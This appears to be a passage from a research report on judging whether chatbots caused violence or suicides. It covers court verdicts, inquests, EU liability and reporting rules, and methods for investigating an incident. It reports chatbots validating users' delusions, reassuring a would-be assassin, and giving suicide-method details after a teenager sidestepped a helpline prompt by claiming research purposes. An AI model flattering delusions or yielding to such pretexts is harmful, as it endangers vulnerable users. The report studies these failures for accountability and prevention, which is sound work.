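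The lawyer also told jurors that Paxil had to be only "a cause, not the only cause", and that they could write whatever percentages they liked on the verdict form. They did not have to explain their choice. The 20% they assigned to Schell may have been for the shootings, or for any failure to tell his doctor about his history. Either way, the figure measures blame, not the chance that he would have killed his family without Paxil.

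Relatives of another man who had taken Paxil before his suicide asked a federal court in Utah to treat general causation as settled. In *Coburn v. SmithKline Beecham Corp*, Kimball (2001) refused because the Wyoming jury had not said which of Healy's three mechanisms it accepted or who the "some individuals" were, and they could be one in ten people or one in a million. Judge Kimball also doubted that general and specific causation can be cleanly separated, because a drug's effect depends on the dose, other substances and existing illness. In terms of sufficient sets, "can cause" always means "can cause in combination with certain other conditions".

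### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Instagram's owner, Meta, and Google's YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M. The jury decided that the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*). The trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide thousands of similar claims.

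Kaley said that using social media as a child addicted her to it and exacerbated her mental health struggles (Fortune, 2026). "Exacerbated" allows for other causes, and Meta argued that her difficulties came from a turbulent home life rather than Instagram. She started using YouTube at about six, so there was little earlier history for comparison. Adults such as Soelberg have decades of records from before they used a chatbot.

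In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram. They then had to decide causation by answering, "Was Meta's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?" They answered yes. They also found that Meta had failed to warn adequately of the danger and that this failure was a substantial factor. On a separate form, they found that YouTube's negligence was also a substantial factor.

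The verdict establishes only that each company's negligence contributed more than trivially to some harm. To answer the causation questions, jurors did not have to name the harm, compare Instagram with her home life or decide whether she would have been well without it, so the verdict does not show how much of her depression or anxiety was due to social media.

The jury deliberated for nine days and split 10 to 2, MLex reports, citing her lawyers. California requires only nine of the 12 jurors to agree in a civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of each was $2.1 million and YouTube's was $900,000, a 70/30 division of responsibility, according to the Daily Journal. Google said it would appeal.

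### What carries over to chatbots

Both verdicts show that jurors can hold a company liable even when the user was already depressed or had a difficult home life. The Los Angeles case is particularly relevant to the Raine and Adams suits because it was a negligence claim in a California state court under the same substantial-factor test. But neither verdict binds another jury or is evidence that chatbots cause violence.

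Kaley's case also avoided the hardest legal problem in the chatbot cases, because her injury built up over years and no deliberate killing or suicide came between the product and the harm. The Schell case is closer to the chatbot cases because it did involve such an act, but the families could argue that a chemical had changed what Schell was able to control. A chatbot affects people through what they read and believe, so OpenAI can more easily argue that the user made a choice.

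In other ways, a chatbot company may have a weaker defence than Meta did. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design. ChatGPT generates its own replies, and the plaintiffs can point to specific sentences. Chatbots also aren't prescribed by a doctor, so a family alleging a failure to warn would have to show that the user or a relative, rather than a doctor, would have acted on a warning.

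Courts can't yet apply the doubled-risk rule to chatbot cases, because none of the studies described earlier gives a relative risk for chatbot use and violence. General causation is therefore open to challenge, although the lack of a figure doesn't mean that the relative risk is 1.

Plaintiffs will therefore have to rely heavily on individual evidence, which is often much better in chatbot cases than it was for Schell. Healy had to infer what happened in Schell's last 48 hours from two missing tablets, a blood test and people's memories of him. A complete, timestamped chat log can show what a user believed before and after a particular reply, and whether he did what it suggested.

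## An English sentencing, an English inquest and the European Union's liability rules

Sentencing judges and coroners also have to determine what led to an act or a death, but not to decide whether a company should pay. An English judge considered the case of a man who confided in a chatbot before setting out to kill the Queen, and an English coroner considered that of a girl who had seen harmful material on social media before her death. Both made their findings after hearing evidence, whereas the European Union's new liability rules let a court presume the causal link in some cases.

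### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On the morning of Christmas Day 2021, Chail, 19, was in the private grounds of Windsor Castle wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. He told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the crossbow when told to. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act 1842. Mr Justice Hilliard heard six days of psychiatric evidence and gave his reasons for the sentence in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023).

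Chail said he formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He applied to the Ministry of Defence Police partly to get closer to the royal family, and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, on 2 December, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea or led him to buy the weapon.

The chatbot could still have affected what he did in the last three weeks. He named it Sarai and told it he was an assassin. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no, much as ChatGPT later reassured Soelberg. On 22 December it reassured him that he could go after his target earlier than planned. But on 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live.

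The three psychiatrists disagreed about how ill he was:

| | Psychosis | Autism | Depression | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Brown, who treated him | First episode around the time of the offences | Yes | Mild to moderate | His state of mind made him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement |
| Dr Hafferty, who treated him | Yes, with critically impaired judgement and control | Yes | At least moderate | He had an emotional and sexual relationship with it and later said it was real |
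| Professor Blackwood, for the prosecution | No; he controlled the voices and knew they were unreal | No | At most moderate | Its support may have reinforced his intentions, but he knew it was AI |
| The judge's finding | Yes by 25 December, starting in September at the earliest | Yes | On the border of mild and moderate | He had a delusional belief that he was communicating with an angel through it |

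Brown and Blackwood disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but both thought the chatbot might have strengthened his resolve. A chatbot can encourage a lonely, angry person who is not psychotic. On autism, Hilliard gave more weight to the doctors who had cared for Chail over a long period than to Blackwood, who had interviewed him for four hours.

The judge found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, and that the illness did not produce it. His psychosis then centred on what already preoccupied him. His responsibility was therefore still "significant", even though he had lost touch with reality by the time he reached the castle.

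The BBC (2023) reported evidence heard in court that Chail's AI "girlfriend" encouraged him. Hilliard recounted the conversations and the psychiatrists' opinions, but his conclusions do not include a finding that Replika contributed to the offences. His clearest finding about the effect of Replika's words was that they discouraged Chail, who remembered being told that his purpose was to live "and so he abandoned his plan". That finding rests largely on Chail's own account, which he gave to the police two months after his arrest.

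The chatbot could have helped both to bring Chail to Windsor and, later, to stop him. He already had a plan and a weapon, and might have gone anyway, but he told Brown that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big part of his motivation. A civil court would have to decide whether he would have made the journey without the chatbot. Hilliard did not have to decide this, because Chail had admitted the offences and nobody was suing Replika's maker.

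### How the sentence reflected his illness

Hilliard had to decide how far Chail could exercise judgement, make rational choices and understand what he was doing. He then reduced the sentence for each offence in steps, shown here in months:

| Offence | Before allowing for mental disorder | After allowing for it | After one third off for the guilty plea | Final sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting to injure or alarm the Queen | 80 | 66 | 44 | 44 |
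| Having an offensive weapon | 42 | 35 | 23 | 16 |
| Making threats to kill | 96 | 80 | 53 | 48 |
| Total | 218 | 181 | 120 | 108 |

The last reduction keeps the total proportionate when someone serves several sentences one after another. His total sentence was nine years. He was to begin it in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, and then move to prison once he had received the treatment he needed.

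Hilliard reduced the sentence for each offence by about one sixth to allow for mental disorder. Like the percentages in the Schell verdict, that figure measures blame, not causation. The psychosis could have been a but-for cause of the whole attempt and still have justified a reduction of only one sixth. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot.

### Molly Russell and the more-than-minimal test

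Molly Russell, who had a depressive illness, was 14 when she died from an act of self-harm in November 2017. According to evidence at her inquest, about 2,100 of the 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

The coroner, Andrew Walker, gave his conclusion in 2022, and the Inverness Courier printed it in full in *Molly Russell inquest*. He found that algorithms had selected some of the material without Molly requesting it, and that some of it discouraged talking to people who might have helped. The material had probably worsened her mental health, he said, and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". In October, Walker (2022) sent *Molly Russell*, a report on preventing future deaths, to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter.

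His wording follows the test that coroners in England and Wales use. The Chief Coroner's guide *Conclusions* summarizes the test as whether an act or omission probably contributed to the death in a more than minimal way. "Probably" sets how sure the coroner must be, and "more than minimal" sets how large the contribution must be.

The High Court explained the limits of the test in *Tainton v HM Senior Coroner for Preston and West Lancashire* (2016). A prisoner had died of cancer after prison health staff failed to refer him promptly. An earlier diagnosis would have prolonged his life only if the cancer had not yet spread too far, he had accepted chemotherapy, and he had been strong enough to benefit from it. The court agreed with the coroner that this was too uncertain to leave to the jury. The judges said it is not enough that a failure made the death more probable. A failure to report would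 not meet this test if reporting would have had only a 20% chance of preventing the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

The court did require the jury's record to mention the failings that the health staff had admitted, and to explain that nobody could conclude these failings had significantly shortened the man's life. A coroner can therefore record what went wrong without calling it a cause when, as in that case, the inquest must examine the state's duty to protect a prisoner.

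Unlike the but-for test, the inquest test does not directly concern whether the person would have lived. Suppose that harmful material very probably deepened a girl's depression and that the deeper depression played a real part in her death, but that she had only a 40% chance of living without the material because her illness was already severe. A negligence claim would fail the but-for test, but a coroner could still find that the material made a more than minimal contribution. Walker did not have to decide whether Molly would have survived without social media, or compare its effect with that of her depression.

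The test resembles California's substantial-factor test without the but-for sentence that usually accompanies it. An inquest has a different purpose from a lawsuit, and the Chief Coroner explains that coroners must not word a conclusion so that it appears to decide whether a named person or company is liable. Walker therefore made a finding about causation after hearing evidence, but did not give judgment against Meta.

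Coroners do reject causal claims under this test. Steve Dymond died after appearing on the ITV programme *The Jeremy Kyle Show*. Asprey and Baskett report in *A review on causation in the Coroner's Court* that the coroner thought it "possible" but not "probable" that the experience had added to his distress.

### Inquests involving ChatGPT

The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for 'most successful' way* (2026) reports on a March 2026 inquest in Winchester into the death of Luca Cella Walker, 16, who had asked ChatGPT about suicide methods hours before he died in May 2025. A detective said that ChatGPT had suggested contacting a helpline, but gave Luca the information after he sidestepped the suggestion. The inquest also heard that a "bully or be bullied" culture at his former school had been a "formative" factor in his mental health problems.

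The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, was concerned that ChatGPT had not stopped the conversation after Luca said he was asking for research purposes. The Guardian reports this concern but no finding that ChatGPT contributed to the death. *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that ChatGPT's failure "directly contributed to his death". A researcher counting cases from the database could easily mistake that sentence for the coroner's conclusion.

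Luca's question suggests that he was already thinking of killing himself, so the chat is weak evidence about why he wanted to die. The chat is more relevant to whether he would have survived, because a refusal might have delayed him or led to a less dangerous attempt. A coroner judging that would want to know what he had already searched for elsewhere and whether he followed the answer.

Charlotte Leader, a 23-year-old from Bolton, had been dead for about a year when she was found. The last activity on her phone was a series of messages asking ChatGPT for help, according to *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. A pathologist could not determine the cause of death, and the inquest recorded an open conclusion. Without a known cause, nobody could say whether the chatbot had contributed to her death.

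Coroners may also struggle to get evidence from companies abroad, such as chat logs held by American firms. The coroner in *Leo Barber* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) warned that the statutory process for investigating what someone saw online did not cover providers outside England and Wales.

### What the new EU directive covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives people who sue in member states a way to obtain such evidence. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules it replaces. The preamble treats a substantial software update as a new product from the date of the update, so a new model in an old app could qualify. It is less clear whether a small change to a chatbot's instructions would.

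The 27 member states must pass their own laws by the same date. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's 1989 act. If a state is late, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can.

The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove negligence. Damage includes death and "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which would cover a diagnosed psychotic episode but not ordinary distress.

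A chatbot company might argue that its replies are information, which the preamble says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader who had a toxic reaction after following an Austrian newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant could answer that a chatbot's software produces the advice itself, whereas a newspaper only carries advice someone else wrote, and that the chatbot's design determines how often it validates a delusion. The Court of Justice has not decided that point.

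### A claimant with an earlier illness

A hypothetical woman in Cologne had a psychotic episode eight years ago and has been well since on a low dose of medication. In April 2027 she tells a newly released chatbot that her employer is tracking her. It agrees with her for five weeks, and she ends up in hospital. By then, Germany has put the directive into national law.

She first has to make her claim plausible, perhaps with saved chats and hospital records. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of how the model answers deluded users, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective, but does not automatically presume that the defect caused her relapse.

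She could ask the court to presume the causal link in either of two situations:

- She has established the defect, and her injury is of a kind typically consistent with it.
- Even after disclosure, she faces excessive difficulties in proving the link, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the link is likely.

The company would attack the first by pointing out that psychosis often returns without a chatbot, and that no study has measured how much validation raises the risk. The second suits her better. The preamble mentions links between a medicine and an illness, and links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The company could reply that she has a complete chat log and that her medical history, not its software, makes her case difficult.

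She could use the order of events to show that the link is likely. Perhaps she was taking her medication in March, doubted her own suspicion in her first messages, and became certain only after the chatbot agreed. In a 2017 case about a hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis, the Court of Justice allowed judges to rely on strong circumstantial evidence of causation where medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. Her history makes her argument harder, because the evidence in that case included the absence of the disease in the patient and his family, as well as the short time between the injections and the symptoms.

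The presumption matters most in countries that demand strong proof. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 65% chance that the validation caused her relapse. An English court would find causation on that basis without any presumption. German judges normally have to be convinced, with no serious doubt remaining, so 65% would be too low. The directive does not define "likely", but if it means more likely than not, the presumption could win her the case.

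The company could then try to rebut the presumption. Pharmacy records might show that she stopped collecting her medication in February, and texts to her sister in March might show that she was already certain about the tracking. If her condition was also worsening just as fast before she first used the chatbot, she would probably have relapsed without it. Proving only that she had the earlier episode should not be enough, because her vulnerability and the chatbot's validation could both have been necessary.

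The directive is more generous than California's rules to someone in Suzanne Adams's position. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim, whether or not they used it, and a company can't reduce its liability because a third party also contributed to the damage. If a court found that a defective chatbot had caused a user to kill his mother, the company would owe her family full compensation despite the son's role in her death. The company could seek a reduction only if the victim was herself at fault. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would also have made causation easier to prove in negligence claims about AI.

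### Reporting a suspected link under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a company may have to report a death to regulators before anyone can prove what caused it. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health or certain other harms. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The company would still have to report the incident, even though the doctor chose the treatment.

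Providers of high-risk systems must report an incident once they establish a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough, and the limit is 10 days. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

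The Act does not class a general chatbot as high-risk merely because people confide in it, but it has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to report relevant information about serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained power to enforce this in August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

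A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, adds deadlines. A company that suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to a death should send a first report within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. If the Greenwich killing happened in an EU country today, OpenAI could have to report it based on Soelberg's published chats, long before a court could decide whether Adams would have lived if those chats had not taken place.

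## Investigating a new incident step by step

Many of the disputes described so far are about evidence that is missing, sealed or incomplete, such as full chat logs, toxicology results, or a record of what someone believed before the first chat. Investigators who start early on a new incident can still collect much of it. A reasonable order of work is:

1. Preserve the chatbot accounts, and take blood, urine and hair samples.
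2. Write down the rival explanations, and what would count against each, before reading anyone's selected quotations.
3. Put all the records on one timeline.
4. Interview the people who knew the person.
5. Test what else the chatbot could have replied.
6. Weigh the evidence and word the finding.

This section again uses the hammer attack as its example, in which a man with a history of psychosis took amphetamine, slept little and wrote to a chatbot about his neighbour for six weeks.

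### Preserving the account

A request to the chatbot company to preserve its data should go out within days. OpenAI's usual practice has been to erase deleted and temporary chats after about 30 days. Police can copy a phone, but a phone does not hold everything that shaped a reply. The request should cover:

- every chat, including deleted and temporary ones, with edits, regenerated replies, uploads and the time of each message;
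- saved memories and the user's settings, with the dates on which they changed;
- the exact model version behind each reply, and the company's hidden instructions to it;
- safety flags, staff reviews and bans;
- any other accounts, since the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second one after her ban.

An investigator needs to know how the person accessed the model as well as which model it was, because the same model can respond differently in an app and through an API, the programming interface that most researchers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports 56 conversations in which another model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas. The conversations were with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half in ChatGPT and half through the API. GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API.

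The results also depended on the test date. When GPT-5 was tested through the API in August 2025, harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, outweighed protective behaviour about ten to one. By October, protective behaviour clearly outweighed harmful behaviour. The ratios are rough because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, but a reversal that large is hard to attribute to chance. An investigator who knows only that someone used GPT-5 that summer can therefore infer little about the replies they received.

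### Rival explanations and one timeline

Investigators should write down the explanations early, because a shocking quotation makes one of them seem obvious. For the hammer attack, the list might look like this:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The returning illness was enough | His suspicion grows as fast on days without the chatbot | He grows calmer on days away from it |
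| The illness, the pills and the lost sleep were enough | His suspicion rises and falls with the pills and night shifts | It hardens during a week without either |
| The attack also needed the chatbot's validation | His certainty rises after replies that agree with him | He told a friend about the same plan before the first chat |

The investigator then builds a single timeline from the chats, prescriptions, clinic notes, work shifts, drug purchases, police calls, web searches and messages to friends. Phone activity at 4 a.m. shows that the attacker was awake, but a lack of activity doesn't show that he slept. Each entry needs two dates, one for the event and one for when somebody recorded it. If his sister says in June that he was already suspicious of people in March, the entry needs both dates because learning about the attack may have changed how she remembers March.

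A timeline can also rule out a fault as a cause. Knoll and Gerbasi (2006), in *Psychiatric Malpractice Case Analysis*, give the example of a psychiatrist who booked a patient's next appointment for two months after discharge. The patient killed himself the day after discharge, so an appointment at two weeks would not have saved him. Likewise, a bad reply can't have caused the attack if the man never opened it and it arrived after he had left his flat with the hammer.

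Knowing the outcome distorts judgement. A reader who knows about the hammer will see a threat in "I have to sort this out", but the man may have meant changing his locks. Knoll and Gerbasi describe hindsight bias, in which people exaggerate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, and report that warning people about it does little to reduce it. They advise experts to hide the outcome from themselves as far as possible and consider only what the defendant knew, or should have known, at the time. Hiding the outcome is fairly easy with chat logs. An investigator can mix the man's messages with those of users who hurt nobody, and ask raters who know nothing of the attack to score all of them.

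### What toxicology can show

A blood test can show that a drug was in the body when the blood was drawn. To say that the person was intoxicated during the attack, a toxicologist also has to account for the time between the attack and the test. People typically clear alcohol at about 0.015 to 0.02 percentage points an hour, so an attacker with a blood alcohol of 0.08% could test negative four to six hours later. *Trends in toxicological findings and drug seizures of MDMA in New Zealand* notes that some drivers may likewise have had alcohol in their blood when they crashed but none by the time of the test. Urine tests can detect drug use over several days, so they are even less useful for judging whether someone was intoxicated at a particular hour.

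Drug concentrations can keep changing after death. According to *Thinking beyond blood*, some drugs seep from the tissues into the blood near the heart and raise the reading there, while others, including cocaine and the antipsychotic olanzapine, can break down. A low olanzapine reading is therefore weak evidence that a patient had stopped taking it. *Difficulties associated with the interpretation of postmortem toxicology* (Stephenson, Van Den Heuvel and colleagues, 2024) also lists bacteria, genetic differences, attempts at resuscitation and the person's tolerance as complications.

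Tolerance matters especially with stimulants and sedatives, because a dose that overwhelms a first-time user may barely affect a regular one. *Guidelines for Collection of Biological Samples for Clinical and Forensic Toxicological Analysis* calls it "irresponsible" to interpret toxicology results, particularly those from after death, only by comparing them with published therapeutic, toxic and fatal ranges, which often overlap.

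The wording of a laboratory report can also mislead. A draft of the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Reports and Testimony in Forensic Toxicology* (2025) tells American laboratories to write "not detected" rather than "negative", unless the law requires the older term, and to list the drugs they looked for and did not find. A report that no drugs were detected does not rule out a drug the laboratory never tested for, and a laboratory could easily miss a newer substance such as 7-OH this way.

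Even a perfectly accurate drug test on the day of the hammer attack would not show whether amphetamine had helped to create the suspicion in April, since a belief can outlast the drug that encouraged it. There is also no routine blood test that would show six weeks of short sleep.

### Reconstructing a dead person's state of mind

When the person has died, as Soelberg and Adam Raine did, experts may carry out a psychological autopsy. They interview people close to the person and read medical, police and personal records to work out the person's state of mind. *The Psychological Autopsy* (Jacobs and Klein-Benheim, 1995) traces the method to the psychologist Edwin Shneidman, who developed it with Los Angeles officials to decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. Experts later used it in lawsuits to argue about why someone had died.

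A psychological autopsy works best when a person's life changed abruptly. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim describe a healthy 39-year-old with no psychiatric history who received a severe electric shock from a new drill. He became forgetful and depressed, and killed himself about five weeks later. The autopsy linked the shock to the depression and the depression to the suicide.

Their account of a bank's chief executive who killed himself while the bank was in trouble is less convincing. They attribute his death to a vulnerable personality rather than to stress at work. But, like Schell's depression and Paxil, the vulnerability and the stress could both have been necessary.

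*How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment* (Zhang, Wang and Fang, 2018) tested how much informants know by asking 416 young people in rural China about 64 kinds of recent life event, then asking two people who knew each of them the same questions. One informant was usually a close relative and the other a friend, colleague or neighbour. At least one of the two reported a problem for 73% of the young people with a family event, 62% of those with a health event, 45% of those with an event at work or school, and 22% of those with a legal or miscellaneous event.

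Zhang and colleagues conclude that informants often miss events but seldom invent them. Their evidence is weaker for rare events. Informants reported legal or miscellaneous events for 43 people, but only 11 of those people reported one themselves. Some of the other 32 may have hidden an embarrassing problem from the interviewer. Either way, investigators should use police records, rather than relatives' accounts, to establish a person's contacts with police.

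These informants were also describing living people, whereas grief can bias memories of the dead in different directions. *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers* notes that parents tend to remember a dead child favourably and forget problems, but that a diagnosis of depression may also help them explain the death. *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* warns that, after a suicide, informants may overemphasise impulsive or aggressive behaviour. Diagnoses based on informants' accounts seem more reliable. *Are school difficulties an early sign for mental disorder diagnosis* cites research in which they agreed with diagnoses in medical charts.

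In chatbot cases, relatives often learn about the conversations only after the death. They may then reinterpret a period when the person was quiet as the start of an obsession. *The epistemology of death* (Kaya, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of unintentional reinterpretation. Interviewers should therefore ask about sleep, drugs and mood before they mention the chatbot or show anyone the logs. The paper also warns that the people willing to be interviewed may not be typical of those who knew the person.

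Lawsuits make the problem worse because a family suing a chatbot company has a reason to focus on the chatbot when recalling events, and the company has a reason to look for failings in the family. Critics quoted by Jacobs and Klein-Benheim object to psychological autopsies that experts prepare for a lawsuit, particularly those that rely on answers to lawyers' questions instead of standard interviews. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim defend the method and do not think the expert must interview every witness in person. Snider, Hane and Berman, in *Standardizing the Psychological Autopsy*, proposed a standard protocol because, without one, a judge could exclude the evidence under *Daubert*. Kaya and colleagues report that no protocol is universally accepted.

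A psychological autopsy of the comedian Lenny Bruce used only material written before he died and checked facts against another source, which is a useful precaution in chatbot cases too. A text that a friend sent before the incident is better evidence than the same friend's statement after a lawsuit. The chat log was also written at the time, but people exaggerate, joke and play roles with chatbots, so it does not directly record what they believed.

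If the attacker survives, investigators can ask him what led to the attack, but he may want a court to believe that the chatbot, the drug or the illness was in control.

### Replaying the conversation

Researchers can give a person's messages to a model again and see what it writes. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 589 excerpts of real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm, taken from the logs described earlier. Most excerpts were about 20 messages long. At each user message, the model being tested saw the original transcript up to that point and wrote one reply, which the researchers left out of later tests. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. On messages that people had also labelled, this kind of automated judgement was right about 78% of the time.

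| Replies from | Delusional behaviour | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |

The gap between the top two rows shows why rerunning a single exchange can mislead. Moore and colleagues picked these stretches of conversation because the original replies were harmful, so new replies were likely to look better even if GPT-4o had not changed. A company that reruns the message behind the worst reply in a lawsuit and gets a sensible answer may have shown only that the original reply was unusually bad. Running the same message 100 times and reporting how often each kind of answer appears would be more informative.

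The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of other conversations, and it may have used a different version of the model. Moore and colleagues think these differences could explain part of the gap. If so, a replay could make the original chatbot look safer than it was.

Leaving out earlier messages can have the same effect. When the researchers added 350 of them, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Replaying only the last evening before the hammer attack could therefore miss the influence of the previous six weeks.

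Keeping the original history creates a different problem if the alleged fault is six weeks of validation. The replay changes only the last reply and leaves nearly all of that validation in place, whereas a safer chatbot might have steered the conversation elsewhere in the first week.

Simulated users, like those in *Lost in Delusion*, avoid this because they respond to what the chatbot writes. Aquilina and colleagues ran each of those conversations for 16 turns. When the conversation reached self-harm or harm to others, the small model OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but only 22% of those with one. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the users' distress, the models detected it almost equally often in both groups. This suggests that the delusion interfered with acting on the warning signs.

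However, another model generates the simulated user's reactions. The simulations also left out delusions of persecution and delusions caused by drugs, which matter most in the hammer attack.

Neither study shows how a chatbot's replies affected a particular person. Aquilina and colleagues say they measured replies, not clinical outcomes. A user may ignore a chatbot that validates nearly everything, or act on a single reply from one that rarely does. If the full log survives, it already records what the chatbot wrote, so the model's general tendency adds little on that point. The tendency is more useful for deciding whether a safer reply was feasible, whether the fault lay in the design, and what any missing chats probably contained. The investigator still has to show that the replies changed what the man believed, and that this change led to the attack.

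### Weighing the evidence with numbers

Investigators can check their reasoning by putting numbers on it, as in this example with invented figures. The claim is that, without the chatbot's validation, the man would not have attacked his neighbour in May. Suppose an investigator gives this a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, before looking at the detailed evidence. The investigator then estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives an evidence ratio.

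| Evidence | Likelihood if the claim is true | Likelihood if it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doubted his suspicion until the chatbot agreed with it | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| He was carrying the timeline it had helped him write | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| He had told a friend before the first chat that he would hurt the neighbour | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the three ratios:

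1/4 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 to 1 are a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

Ideally, the starting odds would come from a study of similar attackers that estimated how many of the attacks depended on validation. No such study exists, and base rates show only how many coincidences to expect, so the investigator has to choose a figure and defend it. If that figure already accounts for the illness and the amphetamine, the investigator can't count either again as separate evidence.

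The "false" column is easier to fill in. Researchers could count how many psychotic attackers who never used a chatbot had suddenly lost their doubts or had threatened the victim weeks earlier. The "true" column is mostly expert judgement, because nobody can observe which attacks depended on a chatbot. Several experts should estimate its values separately, without knowing which side is paying them.

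Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one measures what its evidence adds to the evidence before it. Suppose the chatbot helped to write the timeline on the same evening that the man lost his doubts. Among people who lose their doubts that way, perhaps 60% would carry such a timeline when the claim is true and 50% when it is false. The ratio then falls from 2 to 1.2, and the final probability from 43% to 31%. The error can be much larger. If ten similar validating replies repeat one fact, an investigator who treated them as ten separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3, would wrongly multiply the odds by 59,049 and become almost certain.

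The starting figure also matters a great deal. The three original ratios multiply to 3, which gives:

| Starting chance | Starting odds | Odds after the evidence | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 33% | 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 | 75% |

Two experts could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether the claim is more likely true than not. With these ratios, the final chance is above 50% only if the starting chance is above 25%. An honest report would give the range of starting chances the expert considers reasonable and the resulting range of final chances.

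### Wording the finding

A report that calls a chatbot "linked to" an attack could mean almost anything. It is better to choose between three findings, each of which requires more evidence than the one before:

| Finding | Model wording for the hammer attack |
|---|---|
| Present | "He used the chatbot for six weeks before the attack, and it repeatedly agreed that his neighbour was entering his flat. We make no finding about whether this affected him." |
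| Contributed | "The chatbot's replies probably strengthened his belief about his neighbour, and that belief was one of his reasons for the attack. We cannot say whether he would have attacked without them." |
| Would not have happened without | "If the chatbot had not agreed with his belief, he probably would not have attacked his neighbour in May. His illness and amphetamine use may also have been necessary." |

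An investigator needs only an authentic log to describe chatbot use as "present" in an incident. Saying that it "contributed" requires evidence that the user's beliefs or plans changed in response to the replies, such as doubts that disappeared after the chatbot agreed with him. The strongest wording also requires a realistic account of what he would have done after a safer reply.

The toxicology standard has a rule that would suit all three. It requires experts to list the assumptions behind an opinion, its known limits and any conflicts of interest, and to say that new information could change it. In a report on the hammer attack, the expert might write that the opinion assumes the log is complete and is limited because no blood sample was taken until the next day.

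At 43%, the investigator could not use the strongest wording but could still find that the chatbot contributed, if the logs supported that finding. The report should say that the evidence "does not show that the attack would not have happened without the chatbot". It should not say that the attack would have happened anyway, because a 57% chance is far from certain and a different starting figure could have reversed the answer.
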